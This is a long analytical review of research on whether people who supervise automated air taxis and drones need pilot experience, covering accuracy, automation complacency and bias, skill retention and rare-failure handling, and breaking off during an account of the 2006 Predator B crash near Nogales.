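The participants watched a 33-minute video of a supervisor's screen, which showed the view ahead, a moving map, six standard flight instruments and a panel of messages about the aircraft. An automated system flew the aircraft. The video included 21 events, with one of low, one of medium and one of high danger in each of seven phases from taxiing to landing. At each event, the researchers paused the video and gave participants 45 seconds to choose one of three responses. Two of the responses were always available: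 leaving the aircraft to the automation, or taking over and flying it manually, although no participant flew an aircraft. Participants then rated their confidence in the choice from 1 to 10. Two experienced pilots of uncrewed aircraft had decided in advance which response to each event was best, and they agreed on all 21.

| Group (15 people each) | Mean age | Correct, out of 21 | Correct, out of 7 high-danger decisions | Mean confidence per decision |
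|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither pilots nor gamers | 39 | 13.5 | 4.1 | 7.0 |
| Video game players | 22 | 14.8 | 4.1 | 8.2 |
| Private pilots | 45 | 15.2 | 4.3 | 7.6 |
| Professional pilots | 46 | 15.7 | 4.7 | 8.6 |

The scores rose with flying experience, but the differences in accuracy between the groups were not statistically significant (p = 0.24). If the four groups were equally accurate, differences at least this large would occur by chance in about a quarter of such experiments.

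The level of danger affected participants' accuracy more clearly than their background did. On average, they got 5.3 out of seven medium-danger decisions right but only 4.3 of the high-danger ones. On the high-danger decisions, the professional pilots got about half a decision more right than the two groups of non-pilots, but still got a third wrong.

Wheatcroft and colleagues concluded that people without pilot training could do the supervisor's job if they had good information and instruction. They thought aviation experience might give a slight advantage but had not been a significant factor. Their conclusion is plausible, but the experiment was too small to rule out an advantage large enough to matter to a regulator.

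### What 15 people per group can reveal

Researchers usually accept a 5 percent risk of announcing a difference that doesn't exist, and they want an 80 percent chance of detecting one that does. For two groups of n people each, the smallest true difference that meets both standards is about

2.8 × √(2/n) standard deviations.

With 15 people per group, the smallest difference the experiment could reliably detect is 2.8 × √(2/15), or about 1.02 standard deviations. The standard deviation measures how widely individual scores are spread around the average, and 2.8 is the sum of 1.96 and 0.84, the points on the normal curve that correspond to the two standards. The standard deviation of the scores was about 3.1, so professional pilots would have to make, on average, about three more correct decisions out of 21 than the control group. With McKinley's ten people per group, the difference would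 have to be about 1.25 standard deviations.

The professional pilots beat the control group by 2.2 decisions, or about 0.7 standard deviations. If the true difference were that large, an experiment with 15 people per group would fail to detect it more than half the time. The researchers would have needed about 35 people per group to detect it reliably.

Calculated from the published averages and standard deviations, the 95 percent confidence interval for the professionals' lead over the control group runs from about -0.2 to 4.6 correct decisions out of 21. The data therefore fit reasonably well with anything from no advantage to more than four extra correct decisions. Most of that range is an advantage for the professional pilots, so regulators can't take the result as proof that flying makes no difference.

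The experiment may have favoured the pilots, because they already knew how to read the six flight instruments and because experts with piloting experience chose the correct answers. The gamers had experience with flight simulators, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Could Video Gamers Make Better Drone Pilots*, which may have narrowed the gap between them and the pilots. The control group, which had the lowest score, is therefore a better stand-in for a recruit with no aviation knowledge.

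### Confidence and accuracy

The groups differed more in confidence than in accuracy. Professional pilots and gamers were both significantly more confident than the control group. Confidence helps a supervisor only if it is higher when the decision is right, because a supervisor who is sure of a wrong answer has no reason to check it or ask a colleague.

Wheatcroft and colleagues therefore calculated the correlation between confidence and correctness for each participant. On high-danger decisions, it averaged 0.27 for gamers, 0.09 for private pilots, 0.04 for professionals and -0.10 for the control group. The researchers suggested that gamers are the best judges of their own decisions under danger and could be a good source of supervisors. But the differences between groups were not statistically significant, and each person's correlation came from only seven decisions. The evidence that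 gamers are less overconfident is weaker than the evidence that pilots are more accurate, which was not statistically significant either.

The experiment provides little evidence that people trusted the automation more than themselves. The researchers also reported that every group was far more confident when leaving the aircraft to the automation than when taking over, and they saw this as some support for automation bias. But the average figures, 38.3 for automated decisions and 16.3 for manual ones, look like totals of several ratings, because no single rating could exceed 10. At each level of danger, the automated and manual figures add up almost exactly to the total for all seven decisions. The size of the figures implies that about five of the seven decisions were automated and two were manual. Dividing each figure by its number of decisions removes most of the difference. Confidence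 was then about 7.8 per automated decision and 8.6 per manual one when danger was low, and about 7.5 and 7.4 when it was high.

It also left out a large part of supervision. The researchers stopped the video whenever a decision was due, so participants never had to notice a problem unaided. They also watched only one aircraft, had no controller to talk to and chose from a short list of answers. A supervisor deciding whether to divert an air taxi would have to recognise the need, think of the alternatives and perhaps leave two other flights unattended. An FAA experiment that varied both automation and piloting experience is more informative about noticing problems unaided.

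### Tests at a supervisor's station

In 2023 Wisk described several months of tests of its supervisor's interface, with both pilots and non-pilots. In the latest round, air traffic control changed the flight plans of several aircraft, and Wisk studied how one supervisor handled the competing instructions. This task is very close to the planned job, so a comparison of pilots and non-pilots would be more useful to a regulator than any of the earlier experiments. But Wisk did not say whether the pilots did better. It said it could not share the specific findings, and disclosed only that it had adjusted the interface and procedures after each round, and that some approaches had improved performance a lot and others moderately.

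Even the full results might not show whether pilots outperform non-pilots. Wisk wanted to understand how people worked with the system and to improve its design. If it changed both the interface and the proportion of pilots between rounds, nobody could separate the effect of flying experience from that of the new design. This is a reasonable way for a company to test a product, but a regulator would need a comparison in which pilots and non-pilots used the same version.

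Wisk also asked whether the supervisor should be a commercial pilot, an air traffic controller or both. None of the experiments described here included a group of controllers, which is a serious omission. A controller keeps track of several aircraft at once and gives them headings and altitudes by radio, without ever touching their controls. If experience in an existing aviation job helps supervisors, experience as a controller may help more than experience as a pilot.

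Wisk's 2026 simulation with NASA, in which one person supervised three aircraft, does not settle whether pilots outperform non-pilots. AIN reported that engineers connected Wisk's laboratory in Mountain View to NASA's full-scale airport simulator at the Ames Research Center. Wisk measured workload with the NASA Task Load Index, on which people rate the demands of a task, and the Bedford Workload Scale, on which they rate their spare capacity. But AIN did not report how many supervisors took part or whether they held pilot licences, and neither Wisk nor NASA appears to have published results by flying background. If all the supervisors were pilots, the simulation could show that pilots can handle three aircraft, but not whether non-pilots can.

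No other experiment from 2025 or 2026 seems to have compared pilots with non-pilots at this kind of station. The UNSW Canberra review *Human Factors, Competencies, and System Interaction in Remotely Piloted Aircraft Systems*, published in January 2026, still relied on McKinley's and Wheatcroft's studies to compare pilots with gamers. Its search found more than 97,000 publications on uncrewed flight since 2000, but only 959 (about 1 percent) dealt with human factors. Most of the research on operators' skills came from the armed forces, whose large aircraft and crews differ greatly from a civilian drone with one operator.

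### The FAA's review and negative transfer

The FAA had already looked for this evidence when preparing rules for uncrewed air carriers. In *Annotated Bibliography (1990 – 2019)*, Torrence, Nelson and colleagues (2021) reviewed 88 publications on the knowledge, skills and testing of people who operate uncrewed aircraft. They found little research on whether training should include experience in crewed aircraft, and made no recommendation on this.

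The review does cite a counterargument from Barnes and colleagues (2000), who held that operators should learn the motor skills for uncrewed aircraft separately from those for crewed ones. Torrence and colleagues took this to suggest that transfer between the two might be negative, at least for motor skills, but said the claim needed more testing. According to Aviation Today, the habits pilots may need to unlearn include relying on the inner ear's sense of balance and on peripheral vision, especially when landing.

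In McKinley's landing task, pilots did better than the control group even though they had to land without the usual sensations. This suggests that their old habits did not do much harm. The habits may still have hurt their performance, but their other skills more than made up for it. The experiment could not show whether the pilots would have done even better without those habits.

Motor habits hardly matter to a supervisor, but Pagan and colleagues raised a problem that could still affect one who has no control stick. Pilots are used to sound and motion that keep them alert, so they may find it harder to stay attentive at a quiet desk. The concern is reasonable, but the Navy researchers did not test it. It is also no reason to think that a pilot's knowledge of weather, airspace and radio procedure would do any harm.

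### Pilots are selected as well as trained

Even a large, clear advantage for pilots would not prove that flying had made them better supervisors. People choose to become pilots, some training schools select among applicants, and students who struggle may drop out before they get a licence. Any group of qualified pilots has therefore lost many of the people who would have done badly.

Torrence and colleagues describe how the U.S. Air Force screens candidates for pilot training with medical examinations and aptitude tests, and uses similar methods to choose remote pilots. They distinguish skills, which people acquire through training and practice, from abilities, which are more stable and limit how much someone can gain from training. A pilot who scores well on a supervision task may be showing an ability that the Air Force tested for before flight training.

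The effect of selection could be large. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a flying school accepts the top fifth of applicants on an aptitude test, and that test scores have a correlation of 0.4 with skill at supervising. Those accepted would score, on average, 1.4 standard deviations above the mean on the test. Before any flying, they would be expected to score 0.4 × 1.4, or 0.56, standard deviations above the average applicant on a supervision task. That is most of the 0.7 standard deviations by which Wheatcroft's professional pilots beat the control group.

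Personality may matter too. In Wheatcroft's experiment, the professional pilots scored much lower than the control group on neuroticism, a tendency towards worry and other negative emotions (15.4 against 23.2). Participants with lower neuroticism were more confident, though not more accurate. Barron, Carretta and Rose studied three years of performance ratings for pilots of uncrewed aircraft. Torrence and colleagues report that the study found that neuroticism and conscientiousness predicted the ratings, while some aptitude scores predicted the first year's ratings but none predicted performance over all three years. If calm, careful people are more likely to become professional pilots and also make better supervisors, pilots will do well at supervising even if their flying experience doesn't help.

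How researchers select the non-pilots can also distort a comparison. *Assessment of the mental workload of trainee pilots of remotely operated aircraft* describes a study of 45 experienced pilots, 68 drivers and 41 trainees who had never operated an aircraft. The drivers and trainees first had to learn to fly a remote aircraft in a straight line between cities, and only those who did it accurately enough could take part in the main tests. That rule was sensible for a study of mental workload, but in a comparison of ability it would remove the weakest non-pilots and make a flying background seem less valuable than it is.

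Matching the groups partly addresses this problem. *Navigation Experience and Mental Representations of the Environment* tested 49 non-pilot students but reported results for only the 18 who could be paired with student pilots of the same sex and similar gaming habits. This was better than comparing 22-year-old gamers with 46-year-old airline captains. But the researchers could match people only on what they had measured, and students with similar gaming habits may still differ in spatial ability or in how much they wanted to fly.

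An employer or a licensing authority could test candidates' abilities directly, at far lower cost than 40 hours of flying. This weakens the case for requiring a licence simply because it picks out good supervisors, whatever the reason for pilots' better performance. The UNSW Canberra review describes how the Norwegian police tested serving officers who wanted to become drone pilots. Tests of spatial ability and attention best predicted how well the officers flew a simulated drone. A private licence may also be a poor filter, since many people get one because they can afford the lessons, without having to compete for a place.

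To separate the effect of flight training from the effect of pilot selection, researchers would have to randomly assign applicants who had never flown to either 40 hours in a light aeroplane or 40 extra hours at the supervisor's station. Both groups would then complete the same course and face the same diversions, failures and long quiet stretches. Reliably detecting a difference of half a standard deviation would require about 63 people in each group, more than Wheatcroft and her colleagues tested in total.

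## Does a flying background protect against complacency?

Unlike Wheatcroft's participants, a real supervisor has to notice problems unaided, perhaps after watching an uneventful screen for hours. Pilots might spot a drifting heading or an odd engine reading sooner than someone who has only learned what the alarms mean, because they know what a normal flight looks like. But if they have also learned to trust autopilots, they might check the automation less than a newcomer would.

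Both predictions are plausible. Student pilots learn to look from one instrument to the next and compare the readings, which is good practice for a supervisor. In *Trust but Verify*, an article for the Flight Safety Foundation, Bhana (2010) argued that experienced airline pilots had developed strategies against complacency. But pilots would not need such strategies if experience made them immune. The professional pilots in Wheatcroft's study were also more confident than the control group, but not reliably more accurate.

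The predictions also apply to different kinds of pilot. Someone who has just earned a private licence in a simple aeroplane has flown most of their 40 or so hours by hand and may hardly have used an autopilot. An airline captain has watched automation fly for thousands of hours and has seldom seen it fail. If a regulator required only a private licence, new supervisors would have some practice at scanning and little reason to be complacent. Requiring airline experience would bring in supervisors with much more practice at scanning, but also much more reason to be complacent.

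### Catching a drift before the alarm

The FAA tested both ideas at its Civil Aerospace Medical Institute. In *An Investigation of Sensory Information, Levels of Automation, and Piloting Experience*, Williams (2012) expected pilots to detect failures sooner without an alarm, because they would scan the display more effectively. He also expected a higher level of automation to make people complacent and slower to respond.

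He recruited 32 people. Half held at least a private licence and had between 73 and 3,000 flight hours, with a median of 265. The other half had never flown. None had operated an uncrewed aircraft, and few played video games often. The median age was 23 in both groups, but 12 of the 16 pilots were men, compared with seven of the 16 non-pilots.

Each person took charge of one simulated uncrewed aircraft for about 40 minutes, on a route of roughly 60 miles. Half of them only monitored the software as it followed the route. The others clicked on-screen buttons to change the aircraft's heading or altitude. Williams called this manual control, but nobody used a stick, so it resembled what Boeing's supervisor would do when an air traffic controller asks for a particular heading.

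Williams also varied the sound. Half the participants heard the engine and an alarm that beeped when something failed. The other half worked in silence and had to notice a number on the screen turning red. Each combination of background, automation and sound had four participants.

Each flight included four failures, all of either the engine or heading control. The engine warning came on when the engine dropped below 2,000 revolutions per minute, and the heading warning came on when the aircraft had drifted ten degrees from its assigned heading. Participants responded by pressing the matching "recovery" button, so the test measured almost entirely whether they noticed the failure. They also had to call out any traffic that came within five miles horizontally and 1,000 feet vertically.

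| Measure | Pilots | Non-pilots |
|---|---|---|
| Response to engine failures | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Caught heading failure before the warning, without sound | 3 of 8 | 0 of 8 |
| Caught heading failure before the warning, with sound | 0 of 8 | 0 of 8 |
| Failed to call out nearby traffic | 1 of 16 | 1 of 16 |
| Path-keeping under manual control | Significantly closer to the route | Several made no corrections |

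For engine failures, Williams reported how many people responded within five seconds rather than their average response times. A quarter of those without sound took longer, while everyone with sound responded in time. Neither flying experience nor the level of automation had a significant effect. Sound therefore seems to have helped more than a pilot licence, though the evidence for sound rests on only four slow responders.

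The heading failures are the best evidence that pilots notice more, but that evidence is weak. Three pilots who had no sound saw the aircraft drifting and pressed the button before the number turned red, and no non-pilot did. Williams's test across all four groups was significant (p = 0.019), but the relevant comparison for licensing is between the eight pilots and eight non-pilots who had no sound. If background made no difference and three of those 16 people happened to respond early, all three would be in the same group one time in five.

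It may not even show a difference in noticing. Some participants, including non-pilots, moved the cursor over the recovery button and waited there for the warning, so Williams could tell they had spotted the drift early. The instructions had said that a warning would come at ten degrees, so participants could reasonably have thought they were meant to wait for it. Some of the pilots may just have been more willing to act before the system told them to.

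None of the eight pilots who had an alarm responded early. Williams thought the sound seemed to inhibit them. This fits the prediction about trust, since pilots scanned when they had to and relied on the alarm when they could, but the numbers are again too small to prove it. With the alerts Boeing plans, a supervisor's station would normally resemble the alarm condition, in which pilots had no advantage. Their scanning would matter most if the alert failed to sound.

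### Pilots stayed closer to the route

The groups differed most clearly in how well they kept the aircraft on course when nothing was failing. At the start of the flight, the aircraft pointed about three degrees to the left of the course to the next waypoint, enough to miss it by about 0.8 miles if uncorrected. All the pilots under manual control corrected the heading, but several non-pilots never changed it. Non-pilots also let the aircraft stray on the second leg, after the turn and after recovering from a heading failure.

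Flying experience had a significant effect on both legs (p = 0.008 and p = 0.042). On the second leg, the pilots flew more accurately than the software, which used a simple rule for starting its turns. Williams had not expected these results. He found it hard to believe that only the pilots had noticed the aircraft leaving the route, since the screen showed how far off it was.

A likely explanation is that the pilots had a stricter idea of what the job required. To someone with flight training, an aircraft half a mile off course is a mistake to fix, even if nobody complains. This attitude reflects a pilot's discipline more than their knowledge, and it could be valuable in a supervisor deciding whether a small deviation matters. An employer might be able to instil it by setting a limit on how far an aircraft may stray from its route and marking trainees down when they ignore that limit. Williams's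 non-pilots had only a briefing and a short practice flight.

Close attention to the route also contributed to a missed traffic call. The pilot who missed it had zoomed the map in to one mile to keep the aircraft near the line, so the approaching aircraft did not appear on the screen. The non-pilot who made the same mistake had the traffic in view but was apparently looking at something else. Like the pilot, a supervisor with three flights could easily focus so closely on one aircraft that they lose track of the other two.

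Among the people who only monitored, pilots and non-pilots kept to the path equally well, because the software made the corrections for everyone. Williams did not know whether flight training or personality explained the pilots' accuracy under manual control. He also had not asked the pilots how much experience they had with onboard automation, although the prediction that pilots trust autopilots too much depends on that experience.

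### Why automation did not slow anyone down

Williams found no sign that the more automated condition made people complacent. That is reassuring only if his test was hard enough to reveal complacency. He suggested that 40 minutes might be too short, but noted that Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had observed complacency after 20. Their participants were more complacent when the automation's reliability was constant than when it varied. Williams also kept reliability constant, so by that finding his participants should have become complacent.

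Williams thought the simplicity of the task might have prevented complacency. Parasuraman and Manzey's review, *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010), supports this. They concluded that complacency appears when other tasks compete with monitoring for a person's attention. People in Williams's automated condition had traffic to watch and occasional questions to answer, but otherwise they were free to watch the readouts.

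The failures were also frequent. Williams briefed everyone about possible failures and then produced four in 40 minutes. Suppose that one air taxi flight in 10,000, an invented figure, has a problem the software does not report. A supervisor who handles three half-hour flights at a time, without a break, could oversee 48 in an eight-hour shift. They would wait about 208 shifts on average, roughly a working year, for the first such problem. The experiment can't show how alert a pilot or anyone else would be after that long a wait.

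### Students who missed what the aid missed

Students did become complacent in a simulation built to keep people busier. Skitka's *Automation*, a report for NASA, describes an experiment in which 80 undergraduates used a joystick to keep a marker on a moving target while watching four gauges and a map. They had to press a button when a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a waypoint. Half had an automated aid that announced these events and recommended what to do.

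The aid missed six of the 100 events, and on another six it gave an instruction that the gauges or map contradicted. Skitka told the students who had the aid that it could make mistakes but that the other instruments were always right, so they had no reason to prefer the aid when the two disagreed.

An omission error is missing a problem because the automation has not reported it. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.18 for students without it. A commission error is following a wrong instruction when other information contradicts it. Students with the aid averaged 3.92 of these out of a possible six, and nearly a quarter of them followed all six wrong instructions.

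Yet students who had the aid did better overall, responding correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for those who worked alone. They did better on the many events the aid handled properly and worse on the few it did not. Whether that trade-off is acceptable depends on which events the aid mishandles. For an air taxi, they might include a battery draining unexpectedly with passengers on board.

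The students were complacent about the aid even though they underestimated its reliability. It correctly announced 94 percent of events, but on average they thought it announced only 81 percent. Complacency evidently does not require much conscious trust, so scepticism about autopilots would not be enough to protect a supervisor, whether it came from flying or from a classroom.

### Professional pilots made the same kinds of error

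Mosier, Skitka and others in the same research group had already studied pilots. For *Automation Bias* (1998), they asked pilots of "glass cockpit" aircraft, whose instruments are computer displays, to fly simulated flights in which the automation sometimes failed. Parasuraman and Manzey's review put the pilots' rate of omission errors at about 55 percent. It also reported that nearly all of the pilots shut down an engine because of a false alert, an error that Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000) recounted too.

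Many of the pilots later remembered seeing other signs of trouble that had not been there. This casts some doubt on the idea that knowing what a normal flight looks like protects people against complacency. A pilot who has studied engine fires knows which readings should accompany the warning, and may have filled them in instead of checking. A novice would have had less to fill in, but might also not have known where to look.

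| | Students | Professional pilots |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Joystick tracking, four gauges and a map | Simulated flights with cockpit automation |
| Earlier experience of the automation | Brief practice, with a warning that it could fail | Regular work with highly automated aircraft |
| Unreported problems missed | 41% | About 55% |
| Response to false information | Followed 65% of wrong instructions | Nearly all shut down the engine |
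| Comparison group without the aid | Yes; missed 3% | None |

The comparison shows that professional pilots still often made both kinds of error, but it doesn't show that they were worse than the students. The students had clear rules about which source to believe and only had to press one button for each event. The pilots were managing a flight, and some of the failures may have been harder to see than a gauge in a red zone. Obeying a fire warning may also be a reasonable choice, because a pilot who ignores a real fire risks far more than one who needlessly shuts down one of two engines.

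Complacency also affects pilots who do not fly for airlines. Galster and Parasuraman (2001) looked for ways to counter the loss of performance it caused in instrument-rated general aviation pilots, who mostly fly light aircraft. The pilots' instrument training had not prevented it.

An older NASA simulation, *General aviation single pilot IFR autopilot study*, also suggests that more automation can produce more mistakes in instrument flying. It compared five levels of autopilot, from none to one that followed the horizontal and vertical path. A middle level, in which the autopilot held a heading the pilot selected, reduced workload the most. The most automated level had the most blunders. Blunders may include wrong settings as well as failures that nobody noticed, so this is only indirect evidence of complacency.

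Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that both complacency and automation bias occur in experts as well as beginners, that simple practice does not overcome complacency, and that training and instructions do not prevent automation bias. This is strong evidence against treating a flying background as a safeguard, though these problems could still be less common in pilots than in non-pilots. Testing this would require giving both groups the same demanding task with the same rare failures. Williams gave them the same task, but not a demanding one with rare failures, and no experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have run this test.

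### Training that makes people check

The review's conclusion about training may be slightly too pessimistic. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) tested people who were not pilots, alone and in pairs, with different instructions. Training about automation bias and the errors it causes reduced commission errors but not omission errors. This makes sense because a trained supervisor can check a recommendation but has no prompt to look for a problem when no alert has sounded.

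Two people working together were as likely as one person alone to miss a problem that the automation had not reported, and as likely to follow a wrong instruction. An operator therefore cannot assume that a second supervisor will catch what the first one misses, even if the second is a licensed pilot and the first is not.

Letting trainees experience automation failures is more promising than warning them. *Misuse of Automated Decision Aids* (Bahner, Hüper and Manzey, 2008) tested 24 people on a simulated industrial-style control task in which an automated aid diagnosed faults. Participants who had met wrong diagnoses during training later checked the aid's advice more thoroughly, though still not completely. The most complacent participants were the ones likely to follow a wrong diagnosis. The researchers regarded exposure to failures as a useful precaution but not a full solution.

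That kind of training needs a simulator and convincing failures, but not an aeroplane. The most useful failures would be specific to the supervisor's own system, such as a frozen route display or a wrong energy forecast. Pilots do practise for emergencies, and an instructor can cover an instrument to see whether the student notices. But a student in a basic light aeroplane learns to notice when something they are using to fly fails, whereas a supervisor has to notice when software fails after flying the aircraft well without them, perhaps for months.

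The experiments also don't show how long the benefit lasts. A trainee who sees ten failures in a week and then none for a year may check no more than they did before the training. Repeating the simulator sessions would be an obvious precaution, with failures at unpredictable times and sometimes none at all. An employer could provide these sessions for both pilots and non-pilots, and a regulator could inspect the records or test the supervisors itself.

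Another approach is adaptive automation, in which the computer takes over a task when the operator is busy and returns it when the operator has time to spare. Researchers have reported benefits for both pilots and non-pilots, and simulator studies with instrument-rated pilots found advantages over a fixed division of work. Wisk's supervisor could not take over the steering, but software could give the supervisor back some of the mental work. For example, it might prompt the supervisor to estimate the battery charge at landing before displaying its own figure, and it could stop these prompts when another flight needed attention.

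Asking supervisors about the state of a flight while it is under way may reduce complacency, even if their answers have no effect on the flight. It seemed to do so in a small simulation with airline pilots. Like adaptive automation, this depends on the design of the station. The questions might irritate an experienced supervisor, and a question during a diversion could do more harm than good, so a company would have to test the timing.

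### Does being answerable make a supervisor more careful?

A personal licence, whether or not it requires cockpit experience, might also reduce complacency, because a supervisor who can lose it has a reason to keep checking. Mosier and colleagues tested something similar by making some of their pilots accountable for their performance, but this made no significant difference to their errors.

Pilots who said they felt accountable, regardless of what the researchers had told them, were more likely to check the automation against other information and made fewer errors. This finding came from an analysis done after the experiment, so it can't establish that feeling accountable caused the checking. Conscientious pilots may be more likely both to feel accountable and to check.

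Losing a licence is also a much more serious threat than having to explain oneself to a researcher, so the experiment does not rule out an effect. But a licence would be a blunt remedy for inattention. The state could punish a supervisor after an investigation showed that they had missed something, whereas the employer could use the station's records to see each week whether they were checking at all.

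## Does a flying background help when something rare fails?

Once a supervisor knows that something is wrong, they have to work out what has happened, decide what to do and then do it. Flying experience could help with any of these steps, but probably not equally. A Wisk supervisor acts by sending a command and telling the people it affects, so skill at handling the controls doesn't help here, though a pilot's habits with checklists and radio calls might.

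Diagnosis matters when different faults call for different commands. In a hypothetical case, an air taxi's predicted battery charge at landing starts to fall, but not yet far enough for the aircraft to divert by itself.

| Possible cause | What else the supervisor would see | Sensible command |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger headwind than forecast | Low ground speed, normal power use | Divert to a closer site |
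| Failing battery cell | One pack losing voltage and heating up | Land as soon as possible |
| Faulty sensor | Charge reading jumps; voltage and current stay steady | Continue, with a diversion ready |

A pilot would probably recognise the headwind, because anyone who learns to navigate learns how wind affects fuel use. But lessons in a petrol-engined aeroplane don't cover failing battery cells, so the supervisor needs to know this particular aircraft to recognise one.

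A supervisor has so few commands available that they can sometimes act without a full diagnosis. Landing at the nearest suitable site deals with the headwind or the bad cell, and is merely wasteful if the sensor is at fault. A pilot in a cockpit has more possible remedies and so more need to know the exact cause. But the nearest site may be the wrong one, for example if a storm is about to reach it. Knowledge of weather would then help the supervisor choose where to land, whatever had caused the fault.

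### One intervention every 2.2 years

Supervisors would get little practice at handling rare failures on the job. Suppose, using invented figures, that a supervisor watches three aircraft for 1,500 hours a year, and that a person has to intervene once in every 10,000 aircraft-hours. The supervisor oversees 4,500 aircraft-hours a year (3 × 1,500), so would intervene about once every 2.2 years on average (10,000 ÷ 4,500). If interventions occur at random, the supervisor has a 64 percent chance of getting through any given year without one. If there were 20 equally common kinds of intervention, the supervisor would meet each kind about once in 44 years.

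Pilots have seldom had much practice with real emergencies either. At the same invented rate, someone who had just flown the 250 hours for a commercial licence would have a 2.5 percent chance of having had an emergency. Emergencies may well be more common in light aircraft, but even at ten times the rate the chance would be only 22 percent. An airline captain with 15,000 hours would have had one or two. Most pilots therefore rely on rehearsals when a rare failure happens, such as the times an instructor closed the throttle and asked what they would do next.

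A company with 200 such supervisors would have about 90 interventions a year, and could turn each one into an exercise for the other supervisors. Operators of delivery drones and autonomous cargo aircraft could help replace the invented rate with a real one if they published how often people intervene, why, and what the aircraft would have done if left alone. That last detail is needed to tell a useful intervention from a command the software was about to carry out anyway.

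### Airline pilots in unfamiliar emergencies

Airline pilots rehearse emergencies in simulators throughout their careers. Casner, Geven and Williams (2013; summarised by the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society in *How prepared is your pilot to deal with an emergency?*, 2015) tested how well this training carries over to unfamiliar circumstances, using 18 active Boeing 747 pilots in a high-fidelity simulator. All 18 responded correctly to emergencies presented in the form they knew from training. When the researchers then presented the same emergencies in circumstances that training does not usually include, pilots often struggled or made critical errors.

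The pilots evidently knew the right responses, since they had just produced them, but they had more trouble recognising when to use them. Geven, an airline pilot, said that people have to learn to recognise an emergency in its many forms, and that standard drills don't teach this. The pilots' weakness was therefore largely in diagnosis, where a flying background might have seemed most likely to help a supervisor.

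Surprise makes a rare failure harder to handle. In a 2015 simulator study by Wayne Martin of the University of Southern Queensland, only five of 18 pilots flying on instruments responded well to a startling event, according to Vector (2017), the magazine of New Zealand's aviation authority. Vector also reports that pilots may need up to 30 seconds to think clearly again. A supervisor choosing between two landing sites can usually wait that long, unlike a pilot close to the ground. But EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, warns that startled pilots can abandon well-learned procedures and do the first thing that comes to mind. A remote supervisor who did the same could cause just as much harm.

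These studies tested only pilots, who might still have done better than people who had never flown. Kinney's (2018) master's thesis, *Physiological Arousal, Information Processing, Performance and Expertise in Expected and Unexpected Abnormal Flight Events*, made that comparison. University students and pilots hand-flew a simulator through engine failures and stalls, some of which they expected. (In a stall, the wing loses much of its lift because it meets the air at too steep an angle.) Participants performed worse when the event was unexpected, but performance did not differ significantly between the university students, the student and private pilots, and the commercial pilots.

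That result is surprising for a task that involved actual flying, but it should be treated with caution because the students and the pilots took part in separate experiments, which Kinney combined afterwards. The comparison may also have missed a real difference, as Wheatcroft's study may have. Even so, a large advantage for commercial pilots should have been easier to detect here than at a supervisor's station, where nobody has to handle the aircraft.

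The kind of flying someone has done may matter more than the amount. In a small study that Werfelman (2023) described in *Managing the Unexpected*, airline pilots took nearly twice as long as test pilots to react to unreliable airspeed readings. Test pilots look for odd behaviour in aircraft as part of their job, which may have prepared them, though differences in who becomes a test pilot could also explain part of the gap.

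### What pilots keep and what they forget

Many licensed supervisors would stop flying regularly, or altogether, so it matters which of their piloting skills last. Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested 16 active Boeing 747-400 pilots who had long left much of their flying to automation. They averaged 17,844 flight hours, including 623 in the past year. Each flew a simulator with various systems switched off, alongside a copilot who followed instructions but gave no advice.

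The pilots' hand-flying was rusty but mostly intact. Only two of the 16 ever practised without the autopilot or the flight director, a display that shows the pilot how to steer. Without these aids, the group missed only one of 48 course assignments during the arrival, but seven of 48 speed assignments.

Navigation was much worse. Without the computer that normally follows the route, only one of the 16 pilots completed the arrival, the approach and an abandoned landing without a significant error. Four never set the final approach course printed on their charts, three descended below the minimum altitude, and six failed to fly the published heading after abandoning the landing. All 16 had once trained thoroughly in this kind of navigation, but none had kept practising it. They could still tune the radio aids, but they made serious errors because they lost track of where they were and what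 came next.

The researchers also made instruments fail, after secretly disabling the system that normally announces such failures.

| Faulty instrument | Noticed a problem | Checked other instruments | Identified the fault | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altimeter | 16 of 16 | 11 | 13 | 12 left their assigned altitude |
| Heading indicator | 15 of 16 | 10 | 9 | 6 left their assigned heading |
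| All airspeed indicators | 16 of 16 | 15 | 15 | 15 triggered a stall warning |

Almost all the pilots noticed that something was wrong, but even those who identified the fault often didn't respond correctly. All five pilots who failed to check another altimeter left their altitude, but so did seven of the 11 who checked. With the airspeed failure, 15 pilots eventually identified the fault, yet half of the group set off the stall warning four or more times. Fourteen lowered the nose at the first warning, as they should, but only five added power.

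An air taxi's software would keep the aircraft from stalling, so the airspeed result is weak evidence of how a supervisor would cope. The altimeter and heading results are more relevant, because a supervisor may also have to decide which of two readings to believe. Pilots who reported practising puzzling instrument readings in their airline's refresher courses did no better than the others. Casner and colleagues suggested that the courses covered only a few familiar failures, an explanation that would fit the 2013 results.

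Mengelkoch and colleagues (1971) trained pilots to proficiency in instrument flying, kept them from flying for four months and then tested them again. Their well-learned hand-eye coordination had lasted, but they had become significantly worse at mental tasks such as recalling procedures, keeping track of position and recognising abnormal situations.

The mental skills a supervisor needs fade without practice, while the hand skills that last are ones the job doesn't use. US rules already reflect this difference for pilots. A pilot may no longer fly under instrument rules after six months of inactivity, but may still fly alone in clear weather after almost two years without flying. Requiring supervisors to have earned a licence, but not to have practised recently, might therefore do little to ensure that they have the mental skills they need.

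The job could preserve some of these mental skills, since supervisors would review routes and talk to controllers every day. Casner and his colleagues thought that pilots could maintain their skills by actively following what the automation was doing. In their experiment, pilots whose thoughts wandered from the flight more often tended to make more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56). But the experiment had only 16 pilots, and weaker navigators might daydream more.

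### The Predator B crash near Nogales

Early on 25 April 2006, an uncrewed Predator B with a 66-foot wingspan hit a hillside near Nogales, Arizona, within 100 yards of a house. Nobody was hurt. US Customs and Border Protection owned the aircraft and used it to watch the border. A pilot employed by the manufacturer, General Atomics, was controlling it from an airfield at Sierra Vista. He was a remote pilot rather than a supervisor, but his mistakes had little to do with manual flying.

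According to the *Brief of Accident* (2007) from the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the pilot had 3,571 flight hours, including 519 on the older Predator A and 27 on the Predator B. The remaining 3,025 or so were apparently in crewed aircraft, but Border Protection required only 200. He held a commercial licence with an instrument rating and was a qualified flying instructor.

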